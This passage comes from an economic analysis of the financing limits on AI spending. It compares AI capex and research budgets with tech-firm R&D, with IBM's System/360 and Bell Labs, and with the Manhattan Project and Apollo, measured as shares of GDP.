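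On these assumptions, a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. If a company spends the same amount every year, its stock of equipment settles at four times its annual spending. The company has to earn 40% of the value of that stock each year, 25% to replace what wears out and 15% for investors. Since 40% of four is 1.6, it needs $1.60 of yearly revenue, after running costs such as electricity and staff, for each dollar of yearly capex. In general, the ratio of this revenue to capex is the required annual return times the life of the equipment in years, plus one.

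| Life of equipment | Required return | Revenue needed per dollar of yearly capex | If capex is 1% of US GDP | If capex is 3% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 10% | $1.40 | $450 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| 4 years | 15% | $1.60 | $510 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 6 years | 10% | $1.60 | $510 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 6 years | 15% | $1.90 | $610 billion | $1.8 trillion |

A longer life raises the revenue needed because the same yearly spending supports a larger stock, on which investors want a return. The larger stock also gives the company more computing to sell. The table assumes that capex doesn't grow. If it grew by 3% a year, roughly in line with GDP, the multiple of 1.6 would fall to about 1.4.

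Total revenue has to be higher still, because it must also cover running costs. If these took 30% of revenue, capex of 3% of GDP would require revenue of about $2.2 trillion a year, or 6.9% of US GDP, at the four-year life and 15% return. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions together were bringing in about $310 billion a year, not all of it from AI. Gains that no customer pays for directly, such as better-targeted advertising on Meta's platforms, can also meet part of the requirement.

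Rapid growth in capex makes the revenue needed to sustain it look smaller than it is. When capex rises by 50% a year, most of the equipment is new and the stock is worth only about 1.3 times the latest year's spending, so revenue of about half of capex is enough. Once capex stops growing, the stock rises over the next few years towards 1.6 times annual spending. Companies whose capex levels off at a high share of GDP therefore need revenue to keep rising quickly afterwards, or they will have to cut spending.

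The same arithmetic applies to an AI project's research budget, except that models go out of date faster than data centres. If each model earned money for one year, a project that spent 1% of US GDP a year would have to earn about $370 billion a year after the costs of serving customers. OpenAI expects total revenue of $36 billion in 2026. Investors might accept years of losses if they expected an enormous payoff, so the return they require limits spending in a race only to the extent that they doubt the payoff will come.

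### Voters' tolerance

A government project needs political support instead of revenue. One percent of US GDP is about $2,400 a year per household, or roughly 6% of what the federal government collects. Borrowing would hide some of the cost, but Congress would still have to approve the money in each budget, through several elections.

American voters accepted military spending that took a much larger share of GDP during the Cold War, so spending 1% of GDP on AI is probably affordable. Keeping spending at that level would depend on how long voters continued to see a threat, and nobody knows how they would respond to an AI programme of that size.

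### Forecasts of a plateau

Some analysts expect AI capex to level off soon. Slok reported in August 2026 that the consensus forecast was for hyperscaler capex of about 3% of US GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, up from 1.4% in 2025. UBS forecasts that spending will grow by 40% in 2027 but by only 7% in 2028, when it would reach $1.5 trillion. The 2028 growth rate is not much faster than that of GDP.

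Forecasts for 2027 differ widely, partly because they cover different companies. The research firm TrendForce expects capex at nine American and Chinese cloud companies to rise by 60% to more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The shares in the table assume that nominal US GDP grows by 4.5% in 2027.

| Forecast | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 as a share of US GDP |
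|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter, June | Five American companies | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion | 3.3% |
| Consensus reported by Slok, August | Hyperscalers | – | – | 3.1% |
| TrendForce, October | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | $1.53 trillion | 4.6% |
| UBS, November | All AI capex | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 4.2% |

The plateau may reflect the limits of analysts' information more than companies' future spending. Companies rarely publish spending plans more than a year ahead, and Wachter and Wachter found that none of the five companies they studied had issued formal guidance for 2027. Estimates for nearer dates have kept rising. Early in 2026, Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year and Alphabet $175–185 billion, and by October both plans were about $20 billion higher. TrendForce had previously expected growth of 50% in 2027.

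Higher prices account for part of the expected increase. TrendForce forecasts that revenue from AI servers will grow by more than 90% in 2027 while the number shipped grows by about 36%, which implies that the average server will cost around 40% more. Some of the extra cost pays for more powerful machines and some reflects shortages. Spending as a share of GDP could therefore rise a good deal faster than the amount of computing it buys.

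Spending could also fall instead of levelling off. Slok calculates that data-centre capex is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, and warns that it could fall about as fast. At that rate, it would take about three years to drop from 3.1% of GDP to its 2023 level of 0.6%. UBS would reconsider its forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing that AI needs, or if larger investments stopped producing better models.

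All of these figures are for whole industries. Even if the AI industry's spending stayed at a fixed share of GDP, the budget of any one project could still change. OpenAI's budget could multiply as a share of GDP, for instance, if weaker laboratories closed and their customers and investors moved to OpenAI.

### When AI changes GDP

The financing limits above rest on the assumption that AI projects draw on GDP but don't affect it. AI that automated a large part of the economy's work would raise GDP, and it could also raise the return on building more AI. Spending might then never settle at any share of GDP.

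In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the last because the number of people who can work with them is limited. If AI systems can do the work themselves, adding chips adds workers as well as machines, so the gains needn't shrink. The larger economy can then afford still more chips.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, models this feedback with an imaginary planner who runs the world economy. At every moment the planner divides output among consumption, computing hardware, other capital such as factories, and research into better chips and software. Some of the computing trains larger models, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks. The planner chooses the mix that gives people the most value from consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. The planner therefore invests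 in AI until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings of Epoch AI's model, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI had put the share at 20% when it announced the model. The amount is large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could take over much of what they do. As a crude illustration, if full automation were worth that $50 trillion a year, bringing it forward by six months would justify spending $25 trillion.

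Potlogea and Ho tried making the planner more cautious. They reduced the planner's expected returns from research because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries, but this hardly changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks. The two changes together lowered the share to about 15%.

Actual spending is far below these levels. UBS's figure of $1 trillion for 2026 is 0.8% of world GDP, so GATE's planner would invest roughly 20 to 30 times as much. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is underinvesting, but they also suggest that investors may be allowing for things the model leaves out, such as future regulation, taxes and the cost of robots. They can't say which explanation matters most.

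Potlogea and Ho consider one of the default results, economic growth of 23% in 2027, extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are not Epoch's forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The model's planner has no rivals, so the results leave out whatever a race would add. But the model does show that nothing in a standard economic model would hold investment near 1% of GDP once AI can replace labour.

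### What companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, inferring what companies must believe about AI from what they are spending. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar just earns the required return, and that companies judge that point correctly.

Their five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2.45 trillion, including forecasts. In the model, a jump in AI productivity by some factor *m* makes companies want *m* times as much equipment, so over the four years they pay for the expansion and for replacing what wears out:

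$620 billion × (1.75*m* − 0.75) = $2.45 trillion

This gives an *m* of about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The table shows the outcomes by 2030, with investment also given as a share of the model's own GDP.

| Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by AI | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards | Investment as a share of GDP |
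|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion | 1.7% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.19 trillion | 4.1% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.19 trillion | 8.4% |

If no further jump comes, investment ends up 60% below its 2027 level, because the companies have finished expanding and only need to replace old equipment. Spending would then have peaked in the late 2020s, even though AI proved as productive as the companies expected.

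Investment eventually settles at a little over a fifth of the AI sector's output in all three outcomes. Investment's share of GDP is therefore steady only while the AI sector's share is. In the model, there is a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030, so on average both shares keep rising.

In these outcomes, AI's effect on returns also matters more for budgets than its effect on GDP. With two further jumps, GDP is 58% higher than with none, but investment is seven times as large. If a project's share of GDP were fixed, that extra GDP would bring a given amount of computation forward by only about a year and a half, at the growth rates in Cotra's model once spending reaches the cap. An extra 5% of GDP would bring it forward by about two months.

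These results depend on the companies being right. If they are caught up in a bubble, the productivity gain is smaller than 2.7, and Wachter and Wachter say the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history. Wachter and Wachter also acknowledge that a race could lead companies to invest more in total than they can earn back, since each may be counting on the same customers. When they repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor, the implied gains still ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Those are the gains each company needs from AI, not independent evidence that AI will produce them. The 50% chances are also an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty.

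### Why the feedback might be slow

Technology can feed back into economic growth without raising the share of GDP spent on research. In a well-known 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, research makes the economy more productive, but each improvement is harder to find than the one before. As the economy grows, a new idea becomes more valuable but also more expensive to discover. These effects offset each other, so the share of workers doing research settles at a constant level. Research also gets harder in GATE, where the same budget improves chips and software by a smaller percentage as they get better.

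Work that only people can do slows the feedback further. If AI did half of all tasks for free, output would still depend on how quickly people could do the other half. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who studied why services that are hard to automate become relatively expensive. As the tasks AI does become cheaper, the scarce human tasks take up a larger share of spending, and the return on more AI falls.

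GATE's equations show how strong this limit is. The table gives the largest factor by which AI could multiply the economy's supply of labour with unlimited computing, under the model's default assumption about how well one task can substitute for another.

| Tasks automated | If displaced workers stop working | If they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
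| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 345 times |

While AI can do only 30% of tasks, the economy can grow very fast for a few years, but it then approaches the limit and more chips add little. Spending on AI could then level off. As AI learns more tasks, the limit rises steeply and there is again a reason to invest. That is why Potlogea and Ho found Baumol effects weaker than they had expected. World output in their simulation grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks, even with the more cautious settings and no movement of workers between tasks.

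Many economists expect much less. Potlogea and Ho cite Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, which would give a project with a fixed share less than 2% more to spend from AI's contribution. The two positions differ largely on how many tasks AI can take over and how soon. A steady share is a reasonable assumption while AI does a small part of the economy's work. The assumption is weakest in the last years before HLMI, when few tasks would be left for people and each extra dollar of computing could replace the most labour.

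## The R&D budgets of large technology firms as a comparison

In MTAIR's model, a race between companies raises an AI project's budget to the share of world GDP that technology firms spend on R&D. The reasoning is that a company that made HLMI its main goal could give the project most of its existing research money. It already funds that research from sales every year, so its R&D budget also suggests what it could keep spending.

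This inference assumes that the company could move most of its R&D money to a single project. But much of that money pays engineers who maintain and improve the products that bring in revenue, so moving it would eventually shrink the R&D budget.

It also assumes that the company couldn't spend much more than its R&D budget. Apple returned $102 billion to shareholders in its 2026 financial year, according to Melamorsicata's *478,8 miliardi* (2026). That is more than twice what it spent on R&D. A company that staked its future on HLMI could also use the money it would otherwise return to shareholders.

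### What five companies spend

The table covers the five American technology companies with the largest R&D budgets. It compares 2021, when the MTAIR researchers built their model, with each company's latest full year. World GDP was about $97 trillion in 2021, and the table uses $120 trillion for the latest years, which end between December 2025 and September 2026.

| Company | R&D, 2021 | Share of sales | Share of world GDP | R&D, latest year | Share of sales | Share of world GDP |
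|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $56.1 billion | 11.9% | 0.06% | $108.5 billion | 15.1% | 0.09% |
| Alphabet | $31.6 billion | 12.3% | 0.03% | $61.1 billion | 15.2% | 0.05% |
| Meta | $24.7 billion | 20.9% | 0.03% | $57.4 billion | 28.5% | 0.05% |
| Apple | $21.9 billion | 6.0% | 0.02% | $45.8 billion | 9.6% | 0.04% |
| Microsoft | $20.7 billion | 12.3% | 0.02% | $35.6 billion | 11% | 0.03% |
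| All five | $155 billion | 11.2% | 0.16% | $308 billion | about 14.5% | 0.26% |

The latest figures come from the annual reports of Amazon (2026), Alphabet (2026) and Microsoft (2026) and the full-year results of Meta (2026). Apple's latest figure comes from MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026). Amazon doesn't report R&D separately, so its row shows a broader category, "technology and infrastructure".

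If MTAIR's rule refers to one company's budget, the level was 0.02% to 0.06% of world GDP in 2021, or $21 billion to $56 billion a year. On the latest figures, it is 0.03% to 0.09%, or $36 billion to $109 billion. If the rule refers to all five companies together, the level was $155 billion in 2021 and is about $308 billion now.

Counting one company or five changes how the company race compares with a government project, which MTAIR sets at 1% of the richest country's GDP. In 2021, the government project would have cost more than the five companies' combined R&D. By the latest figures, the two are about equal, at roughly 0.26% of world GDP, but Alphabet alone spends only about a fifth of that amount.

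### Steady intensity and a rising share of GDP

A company's R&D spending as a share of GDP equals the fraction of its sales that it spends on R&D (its R&D intensity) multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. So if a company always spends the same fraction of its sales on R&D, its R&D spending rises as a share of GDP whenever its sales grow faster than GDP.

Microsoft's R&D intensity fell from 12.3% in 2021 to 11% in the year to June 2026, but its R&D spending rose from 0.02% to 0.03% of world GDP because its sales nearly doubled. Apple's sales grew only a little faster than the world economy, and most of the increase in its R&D spending relative to world GDP came from higher R&D intensity. Apple spent about 2% of its sales on R&D in 2012, 6% in 2021 and almost 10% in 2026. For the five companies together, R&D intensity rose by nearly 30% and sales relative to world GDP rose by about 25%,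 so the two contributed about equally to the increase.

In *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (1987), Cohen, Levin and Mowery examined whether large companies do proportionally more research than small ones, using data on the business units of large American manufacturers. Among units that did any R&D, bigger ones didn't spend a larger share of their sales on it. The size of the unit and of its parent company together explained less than 1% of the variation in R&D spending as a share of sales, while the industry explained nearly half.

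Cohen and Klepper reviewed the wider evidence in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996) and found that R&D generally rises in proportion to a company's size, although larger companies produce fewer patents and innovations per dollar of R&D. Their explanation is that a large company can apply each improvement to more output, so it can justify research that would be too unproductive for a small company.

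This research gives forecasters some reason to expect a company's R&D to grow in line with its sales, but not in line with GDP. Alphabet's sales grew by 15% in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate while its R&D intensity stayed at 15% and world GDP grew by 5.5% a year in dollars, Alphabet's R&D would double as a share of world GDP in about eight years. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so the share would eventually stop rising, but the evidence on R&D intensity doesn't show at what level.

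R&D intensity can also change across an industry when new opportunities appear, and it has risen at four of the five companies since 2021, partly because of AI. Microsoft attributes its latest increase in R&D to computing capacity, AI talent and data, as well as write-downs in its Xbox business. Apple's R&D rose by 32% in one year, and Melamorsicata reports that the company attributed this to infrastructure, including AI, and to staff costs.

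A forecaster who uses 2026 R&D budgets to predict companies' AI spending is therefore partly using AI spending to predict itself. The 2021 figures are a better baseline for testing MTAIR's rule because they included much less AI research.

### How computing appears in the accounts

R&D budgets leave out much of what companies pay for research computing. A company records the price of a server as depreciation, spread over the server's expected life. This depreciation counts as R&D expense if the company uses the server for research, and as a cost of revenue if the server handles customers' requests. A company that buys $10 billion of research servers and expects them to last five years adds only $2 billion a year to its R&D expense.

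The delay makes a large difference when purchases are growing quickly. Alphabet increased its capex by $38.9 billion in 2025, to $91.4 billion, but the depreciation within its R&D expense rose by only $2.4 billion. Employees' pay added $6.9 billion to R&D expense, including $4.2 billion in shares. Part of that came from a charge linked to the valuation of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Reported R&D therefore rose mainly because of pay, even though Alphabet was buying far more computing.

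Depreciation also depends on how long a company expects its equipment to last. In January 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because AI was making technology change faster. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. Meta lengthened the expected life of its servers in the same month and predicted that its depreciation would fall by about $2.9 billion. Neither change affected how much the companies spent on equipment.

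Amazon's category, by contrast, covers far more than research. "Technology and infrastructure" includes the pay of research staff, but also the depreciation, rent and electricity of the data centres behind Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Amazon allocates most of the infrastructure costs in the category to AWS, according to its *Segment Information*. The category also includes most of the cost of developing a satellite network. Without Amazon, the group's combined R&D was 0.10% of world GDP in 2021 and 0.17% in the latest year, and the largest single budget was Alphabet's, at 0.03% and 0.05%.

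Companies that rent computing for research record the rent as an expense immediately. AI laboratories rent most of their chips, so their yearly costs reflect their use of computing more fully than Alphabet's R&D expense does. A fair comparison has to add the cost of research equipment that Alphabet has bought but not yet depreciated.

Companies don't publish how much of their equipment they use for research. If that fraction is *f*, and it is the same for old and new equipment, then

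adjusted R&D = R&D expense + *f* × (capex − depreciation)

The formula subtracts depreciation because R&D expense already includes depreciation on research equipment. The table shows the results for Alphabet and Meta in 2025, with shares of world GDP in brackets.

| Company | R&D expense | Capex | Depreciation | Adjusted R&D if half the equipment is for research | Adjusted R&D if all of it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
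| Alphabet | $61.1 billion (0.05%) | $91.4 billion | $21.1 billion | $96 billion (0.08%) | $131 billion (0.11%) |
| Meta | $57.4 billion (0.05%) | $72.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $84 billion (0.07%) | $111 billion (0.09%) |

The adjustment raises the two companies' R&D by about 50% if half the equipment is for research, and roughly doubles it if all the equipment is. Neither company could do the latter for long, because it would have no new equipment for the services that pay for the research.

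In 2021, counting half of Alphabet's equipment spending as research would have raised its R&D total by only about a fifth, so the MTAIR researchers could reasonably have ignored the difference when they wrote their rule. The difference matters much more now, and it will grow in 2026, when Alphabet's capital expenditure is set to more than double.

The same accounting will raise reported R&D over the next few years even if companies stop buying more equipment. Depreciation on the servers they bought in 2025 and 2026 will continue until about 2031, so an increase in R&D intensity during those years could reflect earlier purchases rather than a decision to spend more.

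### IBM's System/360

IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964, shows how far a company can exceed its normal research budget. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM at the time, later put the cost at $750 million for engineering and another $4.5 billion for factories, equipment and the machines that IBM rented to customers. The total was about 1.6 times IBM's revenue in 1964.

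Spread over four years, the project cost about $1.3 billion a year, which was 40% of IBM's 1964 revenue, 0.19% of US GDP and about 0.07% of world GDP. Engineering alone came to about 6% of revenue, so a forecaster who looked only at engineering would have missed six-sevenths of the cost. But the rented machines earned money for IBM, much as data centres that serve customers do for Alphabet, so the full $5.25 billion is closer to a company's combined research and capex than to the budget of a research project.

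Competition seems to have affected when IBM announced the computers more than its decision to build them. IBM already dominated the market, and its engineers wanted to replace several product lines that couldn't run one another's programs. In late 1963 Honeywell, a rival manufacturer, introduced a computer that could run programs written for one of IBM's most popular models. IBM then hurried to announce the whole family at once.

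The project also strained IBM's finances, and the company sold new shares in 1966 to raise cash. System/360 was a commercial success, and IBM's revenue more than doubled between 1964 and 1970. IBM's spending on the project represents a peak share, because the company was replacing its whole range of computers, which it didn't have to do every year.

### Bell Labs

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a large and dependable budget for decades while AT&T faced almost no competition. AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most American telephone service, and regulators let it recover much of the cost of research through customers' bills. By the early 1980s, Bell Labs was spending roughly $2 billion a year, or about 3% of AT&T's revenue and 0.06% of US GDP.

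Bell Labs is good evidence that a company can sustain a large research budget without a race. But that budget covered many projects, from telephone switches to basic physics. Its income was also unusually secure, because customers had no other provider. The arrangement ended in 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government lawsuit.

### Reality Labs and the limits of moving money

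Meta's spending on Reality Labs, which develops virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, indicates how much of its research money a company can put into one favoured goal. The goal was the "metaverse", a shared virtual world, and Mark Zuckerberg renamed the company after it in 2021. The division has lost more than $80 billion since 2020. In 2025 it lost $19.2 billion on revenue of $2.2 billion, according to Meta, so its costs were $21.4 billion.

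Those costs equalled about half of Meta's R&D expense in 2021 and 37% in 2025. The true shares are lower because the costs include some manufacturing and marketing. Meta didn't spend most of its research budget on a single vision for long, even though its founder controls most of the votes and had publicly committed the company to that vision.

Other companies sell headsets, but none seems to have spent nearly as much on them as Meta. Zuckerberg could keep funding Reality Labs because Meta's apps earned an operating profit of $102.5 billion in 2025. Very large spending therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a race, since a founder's conviction and a profitable older business can be enough to sustain it.

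Meta has been slow to move money from Reality Labs to AI. In January 2026 it laid off about 10% of the division's staff and closed three virtual-reality studios, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division* (2026). It still expected the division to lose about as much in 2026 as in 2025. Meta mostly paid for its AI expansion with additional money.

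Alphabet also gives AI only part of its research budget. It reports the AI research that its businesses share in a separate group of costs, made up mostly of that research. These costs rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, or from 21% to 27% of Alphabet's R&D expense. The 27% is only a rough guide to AI's share, because some of those costs are unrelated to AI and Alphabet's individual businesses also do their own AI research. It suggests that Alphabet could still move a good deal of money towards HLMI, and that it hadn't yet treated HLMI as its main goal.

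### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to draw on, so MTAIR's conclusion doesn't describe them well. They could spend investors' money on research before they had much revenue. After paying for inference computing, OpenAI has about $36 billion left for research computing in 2026, which is as much as its expected revenue for the year and slightly more than Microsoft's entire R&D expense. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 37% of its revenue on research computing, not counting researchers' pay.

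These fractions are far above the 10% to 28% of sales that the five large companies spend on R&D. They will probably fall if the laboratories' revenue keeps growing, but OpenAI doesn't plan for its own to fall quickly. Under its plan for 2026 to 2030, research computing would take roughly 63% to 73% of expected revenue, if inference costs stay within the range estimated earlier.

OpenAI would thus spend more than twice as much on research computing in those five years as Alphabet spent on all its R&D in the previous five. Alphabet's total was $227 billion, according to figures edgar.tools compiled from its filings.

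### Whether AI spending has passed the comparison

One way to test MTAIR's rule is to apply the R&D shares of 2021 to the world economy of 2026. Excluding Amazon, this gives a budget for one company of between $27 billion (Microsoft's share) and $41 billion (Alphabet's). OpenAI's $36 billion for research computing is already within that range, and adding salaries would bring its project budget closer to the top. Anthropic may be just below the range. If it still devoted two-thirds of its computing to research in the third quarter, it was spending about $26 billion a year on research computing.

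The latest R&D shares give a higher range, $37 billion to $64 billion, and OpenAI is near the bottom of it. If the rule refers to the five companies' combined R&D, the level in 2026 is about $200 billion at the 2021 share and $320 billion at the latest share. No single AI project is close to either amount.

An established company's R&D budget is a reasonable lower bound on the total research it can fund year after year. The company might spend less than that on HLMI, since Meta and Alphabet have given their most ambitious projects only part of their research money. It could also spend more, since IBM spent several times its engineering budget on System/360, and investors have let OpenAI spend as much on research computing as it earns.

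The rule's assumption that spending then stays at the R&D share looks weaker than its estimate of the level of spending. OpenAI has reached the level that one company's R&D implied in 2021, and it plans to spend about three times as much on research computing, on average, from 2026 to 2030. That plan depends on investors and on revenue that OpenAI hasn't yet earned. If the money ran out, Alphabet could keep paying for AI research from its other businesses, and the largest project's budget might fall back towards what one established company can afford.

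## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as a comparison

MTAIR's figure of 1% of GDP for a government project and Cotra's 1% cap on a training run both draw on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon. But annual spending on each programme peaked at only 0.4% to 0.5% of US GDP, and that share fell by more than half within six years.

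### The rise and fall of spending

President Roosevelt ordered the Manhattan Project's first major funding, $500 million, in December 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. A full year at that rate would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.5% of US GDP. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of GDP, about $0.9 billion.

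The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944. The earlier date must be right, because Brookings puts spending through 1945 at $1.89 billion and the Congressional Research Service puts the project's total at $2.2 billion. That leaves only about $0.3 billion for 1946, or 0.14% of GDP.

Apollo's spending record is more detailed. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* rebuilds the programme's costs from the budget documents NASA sent to Congress. The table shows obligations, the amounts NASA committed in each fiscal year, which then ran from July to June. Each share is a fiscal year's obligations divided by GDP for the same-numbered calendar year.

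| Fiscal year | Apollo obligations | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.06 billion | 0.01% |
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | 0.05% |
| 1962 | $0.88 billion | 0.15% |
| 1963 | $2.00 billion | 0.31% |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | 0.46% |
| 1965 | $3.20 billion | 0.43% |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | 0.41% |
| 1967 | $3.38 billion | 0.39% |
| 1968 | $3.01 billion | 0.32% |
| 1969 | $2.45 billion | 0.24% |
| 1970 | $1.93 billion | 0.18% |
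| 1971 | $1.11 billion | 0.10% |
| 1972 | $0.78 billion | 0.06% |
| 1973 | $0.18 billion | 0.01% |

Apollo spending peaked in 1967 in nominal dollars and in 1966 after adjusting for inflation, but its share of GDP had been falling since 1964 because the economy was growing faster. By the end of fiscal 1969, three weeks before the first landing, that share had dropped by almost half.

Part of that drop was normal for a space project. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that costs usually peak before the missions fly, because developing rockets and spacecraft costs more than building and operating them. But money was also short. In 1970 NASA cancelled three planned landings, and for fiscal 1974 it requested no Apollo funding, saying the programme had met its objectives.

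The Manhattan Project shrank faster than Apollo. More than 10,000 of its workers left at the end of the war, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, and the project closed at the end of 1946.

Both figures are therefore peak shares, but MTAIR uses them to set a steady share. Later nuclear spending supports MTAIR better. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and was spending close to $2 billion a year by the mid-1950s. That was between 0.4% and 0.5% of GDP, and the commission stayed near that share into the early 1960s. By then, though, most of the money paid for producing weapons in large numbers. A government might likewise keep spending on AI after HLMI arrived, but that spending couldn't help bring about HLMI.

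### Why the published figures differ

Some tables put the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP and Apollo at 0.7%. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives both figures and describes each as spending in a single peak year. But his $36 billion for the Manhattan Project, in 2025 dollars, is about $2 billion in 1945 dollars, roughly the cost of the whole project. The 0.9% therefore compares several years of spending with one year's GDP.

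His Apollo figure covers more than Apollo. The $59 billion in 2025 dollars, or about $5.9 billion in 1966 dollars, is what all of NASA spent in fiscal 1966, including its planetary probes, weather satellites and aircraft research. Epoch AI uses 0.8% of GDP and correctly describes it as NASA's share. The $5.9 billion is 0.73% of GDP for the calendar year and 0.76% for the fiscal year, so it rounds to 0.7% or 0.8% depending on which year is used. By The Planetary Society's count, Apollo accounted for $25.8 billion of the $49.4 billion that NASA spent from 1960 to 1973.

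Cotra's totals of 1.7% of one year's GDP for the Manhattan Project and 3.6% for Apollo's four peak years also look too high. Adding up each year's share of GDP gives about 1.0% for the Manhattan Project and 1.7% for Apollo's four peak years. The Manhattan Project's total of $2.2 billion is 1.7% of GDP in 1941, but the wartime economy grew so quickly that using that year makes the project look much larger than it was. Her Apollo figure is closer to the cost of the entire programme, whose yearly shares add up to 3.1%.

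Apollo's total cost in dollars is disputed. The Congressional Research Service uses $19.4 billion, about a quarter less than Dreier's $25.8 billion. Dreier's total includes launch sites, tracking stations and overheads, and he warns against using an older NASA table that leaves out the early Saturn rockets. The choice of total hardly affects the peak share of GDP, because the 1966 figures of $3.0 billion and $3.3 billion both round to 0.4%.

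Adjusting for inflation causes more confusion. Brookings multiplied Manhattan Project spending by 11.4 to express it in 1996 prices, while the Congressional Research Service, using a different price index, multiplied it by only 10 to express it in 2008 prices. Shares of GDP avoid the problem as long as each year's spending is compared with the same year's GDP. At their original shares of GDP, in the 2026 economy, the Manhattan Project would cost about $330 billion over five years and Apollo about $1 trillion over fourteen.

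MTAIR's 1% is more than twice either project's peak and also above NASA's peak. The entire Manhattan Project cost about 1% of one year's GDP, so a government that followed MTAIR's rule would spend the equivalent of a Manhattan Project every year. It would pass Apollo's total early in the fourth year. It would also spend a larger share of the federal budget, about 4% in 2026, compared with 1% for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 2.2% for Apollo.

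Cotra's 1% of GDP is a ceiling, so it can reasonably be higher than what any government has spent on a single project. The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that the ceiling for a state project is at least 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP.

### What made the spending possible

Neither programme started with a budget set as a share of GDP. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was roughly fifteen times that. The government kept paying because it wanted the bomb. If the American economy had been twice as large, separating uranium would have cost about the same, so the project would have peaked at around 0.2% of GDP instead of 0.4%. This makes the two programmes' shares of GDP a weaker guide to an AI budget, because HLMI is also a fixed target, whose cost doesn't depend on the size of the economy.

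The United States believed it had a rival in both projects. Scientists feared that Germany was building a bomb, and the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space. The rival didn't have to be close to succeeding for the project to go ahead. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that German scientists understood much of the physics but never came close to building the industrial programme a bomb required. American work also continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

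Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's present Moon programme, gives a rough idea of how much the urgency of a race can add to spending. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. Artemis is on course to cost about $105 billion between 2017 and a first landing planned for 2028. As a share of GDP, Apollo cost about seven times as much. Part of that gap exists because Artemis uses a capsule and engines that NASA already had or was developing before 2017. Artemis also has a rival, since China plans to land astronauts on the Moon. The comparison still supports the premise that a race raises spending, and it is one of the few in which the goal and the country stay the same.

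Money could speed up both programmes because scientists already knew roughly what to build. For the bomb, they knew the physics and had several possible ways to make the fissile material, so the government paid for gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium reactors at the same time. Wellerstein calculates that about 80% of the budget went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. The project's spending resembled that of an AI laboratory that spends most of its money on computing.

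The path looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Managers skipped the pilot plants that normally come between the laboratory and the factory, and *The Manhattan Project* describes the resulting breakdowns and constant repairs. As late as the summer of 1944, the diffusion plant lacked a working barrier and the reactors were short of fuel. The government was spending at close to the peak rate before it knew whether any of the methods would succeed in time.

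Each programme also had a definite endpoint (a working bomb or a safe return from the Moon), and the government was both its funder and its customer. Spending on the bomb was easy to hide because the war took nearly 40% of GDP. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially unlimited funding in February 1944 for a project they knew almost nothing about. Apollo needed public support each year, and its budget began to fall before the first Moon landing.

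### Levin and Maas's runway

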